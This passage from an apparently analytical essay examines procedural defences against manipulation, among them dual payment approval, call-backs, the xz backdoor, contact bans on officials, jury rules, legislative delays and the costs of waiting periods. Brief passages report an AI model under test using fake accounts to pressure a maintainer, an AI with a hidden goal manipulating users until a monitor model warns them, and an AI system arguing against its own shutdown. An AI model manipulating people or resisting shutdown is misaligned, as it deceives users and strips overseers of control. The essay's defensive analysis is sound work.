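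Fraudsters will try to change the phone number on file. They might say that the director has lost her phone, or send the company new contact details a week before asking for money. This is the O'Hara problem. Changing a number on file therefore needs at least as much protection as making a payment, and a confirmation call to the old number is a good start. A criminal who has taken over the director's phone line can defeat the call-back, but that is a separate attack that takes more than a convincing conversation.

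A call-back also verifies only the person who answers. If a fraudster posing as the seller has deceived the real finance director, she will confirm the payment in good faith. The company should therefore ring the seller too, on a number it had before the new bank details arrived. If it can reach neither of them, it should hold the payment, whatever deadline the caller has set.

### One maintainer, or two who can act alone

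Software projects face a similar problem because many widely used programs depend on one unpaid volunteer. In March 2024 the engineer Andres Freund noticed that logins on a test computer were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a backdoor (a hidden way in for an attacker) in xz Utils, a set of compression tools found in most versions of Linux. The altered versions had not yet reached most users.

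Lasse Collin had maintained xz largely by himself. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on the project for about two years and gained his trust. Meanwhile, other accounts complained publicly about slow progress and urged Collin to share control, even after he mentioned mental health problems. Many investigators believe these accounts belonged to the same operation. Collin eventually let Jia Tan publish new versions, and Jia Tan published the ones with the backdoor.

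The project had added a second maintainer, but either maintainer could publish alone, so a release still needed only one person's approval. Suppose each maintainer independently has a 5% chance of being hostile or being deceived.

| Who can publish | Chance that a harmful version gets out |
|---|---|
| A single maintainer | 5% |
| Either of two maintainers | 9.75% |
| Two maintainers, only together | 0.25% |

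Adding a second person who can act alone nearly doubles the risk, as Sagan would have predicted, while requiring both to agree cuts it to a twentieth.

AI systems can apply this kind of pressure too. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that an AI model under test had used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project.

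Ten accounts making the same demand may belong to one person or one program, so a maintainer shouldn't treat them as ten opinions. Fixed rules would make this pressure less effective. For example, a project could require two people to approve every release and make anyone new wait three months for publishing rights. Neither rule depends on how the maintainer feels after a week of complaints, although Jia Tan was patient enough to have outlasted the wait.

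The two-person requirement is harder to meet, because a project with one tired volunteer has no second person. Companies that rely on the software could lend the project a reviewer. They would need to choose that reviewer themselves, because the attacker in the xz case was a newcomer who had been helping the project.

### What makes a second approver independent

Lowering the correlation between approvers can reduce the chance of fooling both more than making each of them harder to fool. Suppose each approver has a 20% chance of being fooled (*p* = 0.2) and the correlation between them is ρ = 0.5. The chance of fooling both is then 12%. Training that reduces *p* to 0.15 lowers it to 8.6%, while reducing ρ to 0.1 without any training lowers it to 5.6%.

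The second approver needs to contact the supposed requester separately, through a channel that neither the first approver nor the caller chose. The call-back provides this. Without it, the second approver can judge only how plausible the story is, and the fraudster has designed it to be plausible.

The second approver also needs to see the original request instead of the first person's summary, which may leave out that the sender's address was slightly wrong, or that the seller's bank is in a country where the seller has no office. However, the original may be persuasive, and reading it exposes both people to the same message. It is therefore sensible for the second approver to check the amount, the age of the account and the name of its owner first, then make the call, and only then read the message or talk to the first approver. That way, they form a view before hearing anybody argue for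 the payment.

Finally, the second approver must be able to refuse without being penalized. A junior employee who expects trouble for delaying the director's deal will approve nearly everything, which makes ρ close to 1 whatever the written procedure. Refusing is easier if the second approver reports to a different manager, doesn't have to give reasons, and can pass a doubtful request to somebody else. Random assignment, as Clark and Wilson proposed, makes it harder for a fraudster to prepare the second approver in advance.

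An approver who has stopped checking is easy to overlook. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that flaws in a protection mechanism don't show up in normal use, because normal users rarely try to break in. If one request in 2,000 is fraudulent, someone who approves every request is right 99.95% of the time.

A company can estimate ρ by sending its approvers harmless fake requests. Suppose it sends 200 and has both approvers record a decision each time, even when the other has refused. If each approves 40, then *p* is 0.2. If they both approve the same 24, the joint failure rate is 12%, and the formula gives ρ = (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.5. Nobody seems to have published such a figure for real payment approvers, though it would be more informative than a survey of how many companies require two signatures.

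### The three rules against the five conditions

| Condition | Separation of duties | Dual approval | Two-person rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism, not content | Yes, for who may do each step. | Partly. Software counts the approvals, but people judge the request. | Partly. Two people must be present, but they have to notice a wrong step. |
| Applies by default, with no waiver on the spot | Only if staff can't use each other's logins. | Only if the money can't move without the second login. | Yes in routine work, but there are exceptions for emergencies. |
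| Covers every path | Only the tasks that somebody has thought to divide. | No, if small payments or some systems are exempt. | Nearly, for access to a weapon. It can't stop a valid order based on a lie. |
| Few, visible and reviewed escape hatches | Depends on who can change people's roles. | Depends on whether senior staff can override it. | Good. Written rules define the exceptions. |
| Tolerable failure | Usually. Work stops if someone is away. | Usually. The payment is late. | Yes for maintenance, but a blocked order could matter in a war. |

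Dual approval removes fraud attempts that depend on deceiving only one person, provided that software enforces it on every route the money could take. The fraudster then has to deceive two people, and how much harder that is depends on how likely they are to be deceived by the same things. The call-back is stronger because it relies on whether the director says she made the request, rather than on a second person's judgement. It nearly eliminates impersonation as a way of obtaining payments, but it doesn't help when the real director made the request and is wrong.

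Well-meaning staff can undo much of this protection. Norman observes that the most dedicated workers are the ones who defeat security measures that get in the way of their work, for instance by propping open a locked door with a waste basket. In a finance department, an approver might similarly leave a colleague the password when going on holiday.

Emergencies are the other weak point, because a fraudster can invent one. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) allows people to break its two-person rule only when there is an immediate threat to someone's safety or to the security of a weapon or critical component, and war exercises don't count. The Department of Defense manual allows wider departures from its safety rules in an emergency but forbids some even then, such as using a weapon without a valid and authenticated order. A company could similarly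 let a manager skip the second signature on a payment to keep the electricity on, if it has paid the supplier before, but never let anyone send money to a new account without a call-back.

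## Delays and contact rules in courts, agencies and legislatures

A verdict, a regulation or a law usually needs the agreement of several people, so fooling one of them rarely decides the outcome. But jurors and legislators may all follow the same news or ask the same chatbot, and influencing all of them slightly can matter more than fully persuading one.

Suppose 101 legislators vote on a bill, and each independently has a 48% chance of supporting it. The bill has about a 34% chance of passing. If a lobbyist secures one member's vote, the bill's chance rises to 38%. If instead a chatbot that all the members use makes each one 5 percentage points more likely to vote yes, the bill's chance rises to 73%. Real legislators mostly vote with their parties, so the true figures would differ, but parties can be influenced too.

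Public institutions have long used two kinds of procedure to guard against undue influence. Contact rules limit who may speak privately to decision-makers. Mandated deliberation requires them to wait, hear objections or vote more than once.

### Bans on private contact

An *ex parte* communication is a message about the substance of a case that reaches a decision-maker without the other side knowing. Suppose a gas company and a group of residents are arguing over a licence before a US federal agency. At dinner with the official who will decide the case, the company's lawyer claims that the residents' expert once falsified data. The residents could easily disprove this, but they don't know about the conversation.

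For agency decisions that require a trial-like hearing, section 557(d) of title 5 of the US Code forbids that conversation. The text in the Office of the Federal Register's *Administrative Procedure Act* sets out four main rules:

1. No interested person outside the agency may privately contact anyone likely to take part in the decision about the merits of the case, or knowingly get somebody else to do so. The officials may not start such a conversation either.
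2. An official who receives a forbidden message must put it on the public record. If the message was oral, the official must write a memo of what the person said.
3. If a party knowingly broke the rule, the agency can require it to show why it shouldn't lose the case for that reason.
4. The ban starts no later than the announcement of the hearing, and earlier for anyone who already knows that the announcement is coming.

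Once the dinner conversation is in the file, the residents can answer it. The ban also covers private messages that are true and well meant, so nobody has to decide which ones are manipulative. If officials obey the ban, it removes persuasion that nobody can answer. But if the official doesn't disclose the dinner, the residents may never find out about it.

The American Bar Association's model code, which most states have adopted in some form, bars judges from private communications about a pending case and from investigating its facts on their own.

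The ban in section 557(d) doesn't apply to most federal regulations, because agencies usually write these without a trial-like hearing. In 1977 the Administrative Conference of the United States advised against a general ban on private communications in this kind of rulemaking. It feared that a ban would make the process slow and expensive and deprive agencies of useful information. It recommended that agencies promptly put written messages about a proposed rule in a public file. Opponents can then read and answer those messages, but they have much less chance to respond to what someone tells the agency by phone.

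### An official alone with a chatbot

An official deciding a dispute between a gas company and residents might never have dinner with the company's lawyer, but might still ask a chatbot whether the residents' expert is reliable. The answer could be wrong or slanted, and neither side would see it.

Section 557(d) probably doesn't cover this, because it concerns contact with an "interested person outside the agency". A chatbot isn't a person, and the company that runs it usually has no stake in the licence. Section 554(d), which Open Casebook's *Adjudication* reprints, has a similar gap because it forbids the official presiding over a hearing to "consult a person or party on a fact in issue" without notice. If the gas company had paid for slanted answers, it might have "knowingly caused" a forbidden contact, but someone would first have to discover the payment. The model code's ban on judges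 doing their own factual research fits better because it applies whether or not a person supplied the facts.

Judges' staff already use AI tools. JD Supra's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Proceedings Underscore Need for Strong Protocols* describes two federal cases that came to light through a Senate inquiry. In one, an intern used ChatGPT for legal research, and the judge published an opinion citing nonexistent statements and case law. In the other, a clerk used Perplexity to draft an opinion from information in the case file. Both judges replaced their rulings and adopted written AI policies. One of them, Julien Neals, banned his staff from using AI for research and drafting, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025).

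Other rules vary from court to court. In MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*, the federal judge Xavier Rodriguez said "There are no standards right now" and described 94 federal districts each working out its own approach. The *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) includes New York's interim policy for AI use inside its court system. In California, Santa Clara County Superior Court's *General Court and Administration Local Rules* require people who submit ex parte material, which courts accept in some urgent matters, to disclose any AI-generated text, images or recordings in it. That rule does not cover a judge who privately consults a chatbot.

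Invented citations have caused most of the public embarrassment, but they are relatively easy to catch because anyone can look them up. It is harder to notice when a memo cites only real cases but omits the residents' best argument.

One remedy would be to treat a chatbot's answer on a disputed fact like a letter from an outsider. The official would save the question and answer in the case file, and both sides could respond. Officials may not want to reveal their half-formed thoughts, so the rule could exempt uses such as correcting grammar. Like the existing disclosure duty, the rule would miss anyone who uses a chatbot on a personal phone and doesn't mention it.

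### Keeping outside influence from jurors

Jury isolation means keeping jurors away from outside information and contact during a trial. Usually the judge just orders them not to research or discuss the case. In rare trials, the court sequesters the jurors, housing them in a hotel and controlling their phone calls, visitors and news. The jurors in O. J. Simpson's murder trial lived this way for almost nine months in 1995.

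A juror who asks a chatbot what "negligence" means may get a confident answer that applies to another state or relies on an invented law. National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026) points out that no lawyer can cross-examine the chatbot. To overturn a verdict, a court might have to find out which chatbot the juror used, what it answered and whether the answer affected the verdict. By June 2026, no one had reported a civil verdict overturned because a juror used a chatbot, perhaps because such conversations are hard to detect. The article advises lawyers to ask prospective jurors about their use of AI and to request jury instructions that ban it by name.

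An instruction not to consult chatbots depends on every juror obeying it at home, unsupervised. Sequestering jurors without phones physically prevents them from consulting one, but few courts could justify it in ordinary cases. Collecting phones only during deliberations is much less burdensome, though a juror can still ask a chatbot that evening.

### Readings, second chambers and comment periods

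A reading is a stage at which a legislative chamber considers a bill. Several readings give members a chance to notice problems and opponents a chance to organise. A second chamber goes further by requiring approval from a different group of people. When an agency writes a regulation, a comment period lets the public respond to a draft before the agency decides.

| Procedure | Length |
|---|---|
| Danish bills, three readings | Two-fifths of the members can delay the third reading until 12 weekdays after the second |
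| British bills, two chambers | The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year |
| Major US federal regulations, public comments | Generally at least 60 days |
| Swedish constitutional amendments, two votes | An election must take place between the votes |
| Slovak elections, campaign silence | 48 hours |

A second vote can change the result. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives narrowly passed a huge budget bill with a clause that would have largely stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill but later said she would have voted no if she had known about the clause. Forty days after the House vote, and after many state officials had objected, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

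Comment periods can also change results. India's central bank dropped its proposed one-hour payment hold after a public consultation, as described earlier. This may or may not have been an improvement, since a consultation can let through bad objections as well as good ones.

### Sweden's two votes

Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, can change the constitution only by passing the same text twice, with a parliamentary election between the votes. According to the Riksdag's *Vilande grundlagsändringar* (2026), this protects democracy by allowing time for reflection.

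The Riksdag used this procedure in 2025 and 2026 to make the constitution itself harder to change:

1. On 1 October 2025, members approved the proposal for the first time.
2. In September 2026, Sweden held an election.
3. On 4 November 2026, 399 days after the first vote, the new parliament approved it again.

From 1 April 2027, at least half of all members will have to support a constitutional amendment at the first vote and at least two-thirds at the second, according to the Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026). The Sweden Democrats cast 61 votes against the change. Five other parties alone supplied 243 votes in favour, more than two-thirds of the 349 seats, so the proposal would have passed the tougher test it introduced for later amendments.

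The gap between the two votes can be much shorter. The Riksdag first approved amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association on 20 May 2026 and approved them again 175 days later, on 11 November, according to its *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026). Another rule requires a proposal to reach the chamber at least nine months before the election, but five-sixths of the Constitution Committee can waive it.

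This procedure works very well against short-lived deception. A forged video released the night before the first vote might help an amendment through that vote, but journalists would have months to expose the video before the second. Anyone trying to change the constitution by deception would have to keep the deception going through an election campaign or persuade the new parliament separately.

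In both cases the second vote confirmed the first, so neither shows the wait changing an outcome. The wait's main effect may be to deter parties from making proposals they expect to lose at the second vote. The election also brings millions of voters into the decision, which makes them worth persuading too. On the power curve described earlier, about a quarter of an AI conversation's effect could last 175 days, and a campaign can easily have another conversation with the same voter before then.

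### Whether opposing AI arguments cancel out

If delay works by letting the other side answer, its value depends on what people believe after hearing both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again.

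The debates raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the truth in some sessions and for the false statement in others, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). The single adviser may have been persuasive anyway, since leading equal numbers of people towards and away from the truth would leave average accuracy unchanged. The group that read debates also started lower and had more room to improve. When the final question was about a related statement instead, the improvement was smaller and not statistically significant.

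Another study, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), tested a correction given after the persuasion. Americans talked with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, a model arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and one arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The people who had heard the case for the theory then learned that the AI had misled them, and had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started.

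So an AI-induced belief can be reversed, at least when a correction comes immediately and everyone receives it. Those conditions are easier than the ones a politician faces when answering a misleading campaign. The politician can rebut the campaign's claims but can't make it admit that it lied, and many of the people it misled will never hear the rebuttal.

Two sides given equal time can still have unequal effects. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people had spoken conversations with chatbots. One arguing that something hadn't gone far enough moved opinions by 0.96 points, while one arguing that it had gone too far moved them by 0.38 points in the opposite direction. If those effects added up, a person who spoke to both would still move by 0.58 points. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* covers research in which chatbots supporting rival candidates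 also had unequal effects.

Being right helps in an argument, but perhaps less against an AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders succeeded 81% of the time when they argued for the truth and still succeeded 71% of the time when they argued for a falsehood. Human persuaders succeeded 59% and 34% of the time. Arguing for the truth therefore raised the success rate by 10 percentage points for AI and 25 for people.

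There is also a theoretical case for competition among AI advisers. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) shows that when people get advice from several AI systems, none of which fully shares their goals, competition can force the systems to be fully informative if their biases roughly balance out. For example, an adviser working for a gas company has a reason to reveal what an adviser working for a heat-pump manufacturer leaves out. The biases would not balance out if a legislature were considering a tax on AI companies and all the available advisers favoured those companies.

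A quick response to manipulation may be the most useful. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions, such as choosing an investment, while talking with an AI system. When the system had a hidden goal, it achieved that goal 65.4% of the time. The figure fell to 30.4% when a second, weaker AI model watched the conversation and privately warned the person about manipulation. The warnings also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right decision when the system was honest. An agency could give its officials a similar warning model, but it should choose one from a different developer than the system being watched, since two copies of one model may share the same blind spots.

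### Campaign silence and the last word

The order of the arguments also matters. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time because their earlier research found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. In an election, the side that speaks last may have an advantage, and it can make a claim that nobody has time to check.

Campaign silence rules ban campaigning just before a vote. In France, the silence begins at midnight on the Friday before a Sunday election. These rules can backfire by making false claims harder to answer. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake audio recording spread online in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The country's 48-hour silence restricted what politicians and the media could say in reply. The leader's party came second, but nobody can tell whether the recording affected the result.

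In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), the US Supreme Court struck down an Alabama law that made it a crime to publish an editorial on election day urging people to vote a certain way. The state argued that the law protected voters from last-minute accusations. The court responded that people could still make accusations the day before, and the law would then ban replies on election day, the only time they could help.

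A campaign silence of a day or two is also too short for most of the effect of an AI conversation to wear off. It restricts campaigners, but voters can still ask a chatbot which party to choose during it. A narrower rule could ban new advertisements in the last two days but allow replies to earlier accusations. Someone would then have to decide what counts as a reply, so the rule would no longer depend on timing alone.

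### A longer wait for everyone

Delay gives opponents time to answer, but it also gives a persuader more time. The best evidence on this comes from the eight-week stealth campaign for and against a basic income, which lasted about as long as a 60-day comment period. Velez and colleagues found no detectable effect in any of the seven weekly surveys and no clear sign that the effect was growing.

This suggests that a few more weeks of subtle hints add little. But whoever runs the service can greatly increase the number of users who see them. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had encountered an argument about basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, and the share almost doubled in the next three weeks. A company with a popular chatbot could use the same method to expose users to arguments about any bill before parliament.

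Open persuasion is the greater danger during a long wait. A campaign that can get voters to have a 15-minute conversation could reach many more of them in two months than in two days. Hackenburg and colleagues found large effects from such conversations. Neither a comment period nor a second reading limits how many a campaign may hold.

Delay also can't help opponents answer arguments they don't know about. Opponents can watch a campaign's television advertisement, but they can't see what its chatbot tells voters in a million private conversations, and it may give different reasons in each one. As with the dinner between the lawyer and the official, the other side doesn't hear what was said. Publishing everyone's conversations would destroy their privacy, but a law could require political campaigns to publish the instructions they give their chatbots. Opponents could then see which claims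 the chatbot was supposed to make, though a dishonest campaign could publish one set of instructions and use another.

### Comments from people who never wrote them

Comment periods are open to everyone, including people who use software to submit fake comments. In 2017 the US communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had used software to submit more than 7.7 million of them under invented names.

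In June 2025 the board of the Los Angeles region's air quality regulator considered a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, carried by Government Technology, found that more than 20,000 comments against the plan had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for campaigns. The board rejected the plan by 7 votes to 5, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?* Three of the five supposed senders who answered a follow-up inquiry said they knew nothing about their comments.

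CiviClick's founder told Canary Media that the company hadn't used AI in this campaign, and the company denies sending emails without consent. The comments may not have decided the vote, but two members changing sides would have reversed it. In March 2026, 22 elected officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate this campaign and a similar one in the Bay Area, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). An astroturf campaign pretends to have grassroots support.

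A longer comment period wouldn't help here, because it would give the software more time. The regulator could instead email each commenter a link to confirm the comment, which would stop people from commenting under a stranger's name and real email address. It could also consider only the arguments in the comments and ignore how many there are, so 20,000 copies of the same objection would count no more than one, whether people or machines wrote them.

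The second change is harder for elected officials, who have good reasons to care how many people object. Real people can also use AI to object in bulk. Planning Magazine mentions a British service that lets someone object to housing projects and automatically sends the comment to every project under review. Those comments come from a real person who holds that view, so confirming the sender's identity wouldn't remove them.

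Officials may be tempted to let AI summarise the flood of comments, but the summaries could leave out some arguments. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI models retold political arguments to each other. Competition with other arguments reduced the survival of weak arguments by 15 percentage points and of strong ones by 3. The difference between these reductions wasn't statistically significant, and "strong" meant persuasive to people, not necessarily correct. Even so, the result is a reason to worry that a summary could omit a resident's important objection because it is badly written.

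### Both kinds of rule against the five conditions

| Condition | Bans on private contact | Jury isolation | Mandated deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism, not content | Yes. The ban covers honest messages too. | Yes. It keeps out all outside information. | Yes. The calendar and the number of votes decide. |
| Applies by default, with no waiver on the spot | Yes, but officials have to report what they hear. | Only if the court controls the jurors' phones. | Often no. A majority that is in a hurry may be able to shorten it. |
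| Covers every path | No. Chatbots and earlier lobbying remain. | No, if jurors go home at night. | No. It delays the vote but not the persuasion. |
| Few, visible and reviewed escape hatches | Good. The law lists exceptions, and parties can challenge violations they discover. | Poor. A juror's private search is almost invisible. | Mixed. Emergency procedures are public, but some governments use them often. |
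| Tolerable failure | Usually. Officials may miss useful information. | Yes for a simple order, but long sequestration is hard on jurors. | Usually, though not in a war or an epidemic. |

### Skipping deliberation in an emergency

Almost every mandated delay has an emergency exception, and a persuader who can't defeat the delay may try to trigger the exception. Britain's Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014 is a well-documented case of a parliament skipping most of its usual deliberation:

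1. On 8 April 2014, the EU's highest court struck down a directive under which phone and internet companies had to store data about their customers' communications.
2. On 10 July, the British government announced that it needed an emergency law to keep this data available to the police. The leaders of the three main parties had already agreed to support it.
3. On 15 July, the House of Commons took the bill through its second reading, committee stage and third reading in a single day.
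4. On 17 July, the bill became law.

A year later, in a case brought by two members of parliament, the High Court ruled that part of the act was incompatible with EU law. There is no evidence that anyone deceived Parliament about the facts. But the government had waited three months before announcing the emergency, and members then had one day to examine the bill. An AI-generated recording of a planned attack could create the same pressure without a real emergency.

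US agencies regularly issue regulations without asking for comments first. They may do this if they have "good cause", for instance because waiting would be impracticable. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that agencies issued about 35% of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without first publishing a proposal. Many of these exceptions were probably sensible.

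Sweden adopted a stricter design in November 2026. In a serious peacetime crisis, a qualified majority of the Riksdag (more than a simple majority) will be able to give the government special powers to issue regulations, and the Riksdag can take those powers back at any time. The Riksdag's *Stärkt konstitutionell beredskap (vilande grundlagsförslag m.m.)* (2026) describes the change. Johansson (2026) reports in *Ja till ändring av grundlagen* that critics fear it could lead to abuse of power.

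The larger majority means a false alarm has to convince more people. But the power to revoke works like a right of withdrawal, because the special powers continue if parliament does nothing. Members who gave the government those powers because of a forged recording would have to discover the forgery, admit their mistake and organise a vote. An expiry date avoids this problem. The British act of 2014 was due to lapse at the end of 2016, so Parliament had to pass a new law to keep the act's powers.

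## When delay and extra approval do harm

Waiting periods and approval rules keep things as they are until enough people agree to change them. That protects the finance clerk's company from a caller who wants a payment, but it helps a manipulator who wants nothing to happen, such as a supplier hoping to avoid a product recall. The rules also delay people nobody is manipulating, cost them money, and interfere with adults' choices about their own lives. They may also put careful organisations at a disadvantage against faster ones.

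### Manipulation towards inaction

Suppose a food company needs three managers' signatures to recall a batch of baby formula. The milk powder supplier knows its powder was contaminated and uses an AI system to convince the managers that the laboratory made a mistake. The supplier needs to fool only one of them, because a single refusal keeps the formula on the shelves.

Suppose a false story has a 20% chance of fooling each of three managers, independently of the others. The chance that it fools at least one is 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%. If all three must approve a payment, a fraudster's chance of getting it approved is only 0.2³ = 0.8%. The fraudster's chance therefore depends on how many managers have to agree.

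| Approvals needed | Chance of getting a harmful act approved | Chance of getting a needed act blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Any two | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Any one | 48.8% | 0.8% |

With a single manager, both chances would be 20%. Requiring three managers to agree divides the payment fraudster's chance by 25 but more than doubles the supplier's. The gap narrows as the approvers become more correlated, and at a correlation of 1 both chances are 20% again.

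Economists have studied the same trade-off in settings without manipulators. People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) analyses how an organisation's structure affects both errors. Their follow-up, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), works out the best committee size and level of consensus, and how these change with the organisation's circumstances. Manipulation makes the choice harder, because a manipulator can see which error a rule makes more likely and try to cause it.

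A mandatory wait before every recall can give a supplier the delay it wants without any persuasion. If a baby formula makes three babies ill a day, a two-week wait means 42 more ill babies.

### Letting one person stop and several start

The usual reply is to require several people to start something risky but only one to stop it. Many factories let any worker halt the production line. If any one of the three managers could order the recall, the supplier would have to fool all three to block it, and its chance of doing so would fall from 48.8% to 0.8%.

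Requiring extra approval to stop an AI system is especially risky when the system can argue against being stopped. If shutting down a malfunctioning system takes three signatures, the system, or a company that profits from it, can block the shutdown by convincing just one engineer that the fault is harmless.

But some manipulators want to cause a stop. A false alarm that shuts down a hospital's computers could kill people. A competitor might invent evidence against a safe formula, and under the new rule it would have a 48.8% chance of getting a recall. The company could limit the damage by letting one manager halt sales for 48 hours but requiring two of the three to extend the halt. After that, either the supplier or the competitor would have to fool two managers to get its way, which has a 10.4% chance. The company could also test the formula again during the halt.

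It can also be unclear what counts as stopping. A rule that lets anybody "stop" a process could let one deceived employee remove a safeguard, for example by cancelling a safety test or switching off an alarm. A better rule names the safer state in advance, lets one person move the system into it and requires several people to approve leaving it. For some systems, such as a chemical plant in the middle of a reaction, neither running nor shutting down is always safer, so the company needs different rules for different situations.

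Even a good stopping rule does nothing if nobody asks for a stop, and a manager who believes the laboratory made a mistake may never ask. For continuing risks, an expiry date helps, as with Britain's emergency data law. If an AI system's permission to operate lapses every month unless two people renew it, a manipulator who wants the system left running has to get two approvals. However, a useful system may stop because somebody forgot to renew its permission.

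### What waiting costs people who have already decided

Most people who face a waiting period aren't being manipulated, and many have already thought carefully about their decision. Research on abortion laws in the United States gives unusually good evidence of how a wait can harm them.

From May 2015, Tennessee required women to receive in-person counselling from a physician and then wait at least 48 hours before an abortion, which meant an extra trip. In *New Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Waiting Periods for Abortion*, Lindo and Pineda-Torres (2019) used difference-in-differences to compare changes in Tennessee with changes in 26 other states, and separately with changes in a group of 12 that had data for an extra year. They also built a "synthetic Tennessee", a mix of other states weighted so that their combined figures matched Tennessee's before the law.

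In Tennessee, the share of abortions performed in the second trimester, after 12 weeks, rose from 6.6% in 2010–2014 to 9.8% in 2015–2017, while the share in the other states fell slightly. Difference-in-differences estimates of the waiting-period law's effect range from 3.2 to 4.9 percentage points, an increase of 48–73%. When the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other states, as if that state had passed the law, none showed such a large rise. The total number of abortions also seems to have fallen, but that result could be due to chance. Lindo, one of the researchers, had earlier served as an expert witness in litigation over the law.

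The researchers estimate that the law cost some women as much as $929 each, counting travel, lost wages, childcare and the higher price of a later procedure.

These results don't establish whether women delayed because they were reconsidering or because a second trip was hard to arrange. Myers (2021), in *Cooling off or Burdened?*, separated the two explanations by comparing two kinds of state law across the country since 1992. Both kinds give women time to reflect, usually at least 24 hours, but one lets them receive the counselling remotely and make only one trip, while the other requires two.

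The one-trip laws had no substantial effect on abortions or births. The two-trip laws increased second-trimester abortions by 19.1%, reduced the abortion rate by 8.9% and increased births by 1.5%. Their effects were larger in counties with high poverty or unemployment and in those far from a clinic. In-person counselling might change more minds than phone counselling, but that wouldn't easily explain why distance mattered so much. Myers concludes that the laws worked mainly as a burden rather than a cooling-off period.

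Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who study how the presentation of choices affects what people choose, call this kind of friction "sludge", meaning paperwork, queues and extra trips that keep people from getting what they want or have a right to. The public policy researchers Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide administrative burdens into learning the rules, complying with them, and psychological burdens such as stress and stigma. A survey of women who had abortions in Utah, cited by Lindo and Pineda-Torres, found both compliance and psychological burdens. 47% reported harm from lost wages and 30% from transport costs, while 33% had to tell somebody about the abortion they would not otherwise have told. The survey left out women who never managed to get an abortion, so it probably understates the burden.

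Safeguards against manipulation should keep the waiting period but drop the extra tasks. A bank could let customers confirm a held payment by phone the next day. Making them bring documents to a branch would be hardest on people who live far away or can't take time off work. Paperwork also does little to stop fraudsters, because an AI system can help a victim fill in any form within minutes. A branch visit is worth requiring only if somebody there asks useful questions.

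### Are waiting periods paternalistic?

Paternalism means interfering with people's freedom for their own good. A bank that puts a hold on a customer's own savings to protect the customer is being paternalistic, but a company that requires two signatures on its payments isn't being paternalistic towards its clerk, because the money belongs to the company.

In Grossmann's experiment, mentioned earlier, people who imposed a wait didn't relax their harsher restriction, a cap on risk. The experiment used a game in which a player can open up to 25 boxes, each containing $20 except for one that wipes out all the winnings. The 2,702 American adults in the analysis each set a maximum number of boxes for a player, and one group could also make the player wait a day before choosing.

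In the group that could impose a cap, a wait or both, 39.3% imposed only a cap, 13.5% only a wait and 25.2% both, so 78.0% restricted the player in some way. In a group that could only set a cap, 67.9% set one. In the first group, the average cap was 17.8 boxes among those who imposed the wait and 17.6 among those who didn't. A new kind of safeguard may therefore increase the total number of restrictions, even if each one is mild.

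The rule-makers left players a lot of freedom. On average, they thought a player should open 9.6 boxes but allowed 17.5. Most of those who could impose a wait also chose not to, even though the survey took two days with or without one. Grossmann suggests that people may intend caps for extreme choices and waits for smaller mistakes. The players had accurate information and nobody was trying to deceive them, so people might set rules differently for victims of manipulation.

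The main defence of waiting periods relies on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between soft and hard paternalism. Soft paternalism prevents choices that aren't really voluntary, for instance because the person lacks crucial information. Hard paternalism overrides the voluntary choice of a competent adult. In John Stuart Mill's example, a bystander may pull back a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river.

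The retired teacher in the investment scam is in a similar position. She wants to invest her savings, not give them to a criminal. Holding her transfer for a day gives the bank time to tell her what it knows, and she can still pay afterwards.

This defence becomes weaker once the bank has warned her. If she understands the warning and still insists, it is hard to tell whether her choice is voluntary, because the deception may be the reason she doesn't believe the bank. A relative's veto goes further than a delay, since it can stop her indefinitely. The veto is easier to defend if she chose the relative and the threshold before she met the scammer, much as someone might give a friend the car keys before drinking.

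Waiting periods also fail to meet the standard of "asymmetric paternalism" proposed by Colin Camerer and colleagues, under which a rule should help people who make mistakes and burden everyone else very little. As Grossmann points out, a waiting period delays people who have already thought the decision through as well as those who haven't.

### Competition and rubber-stamping

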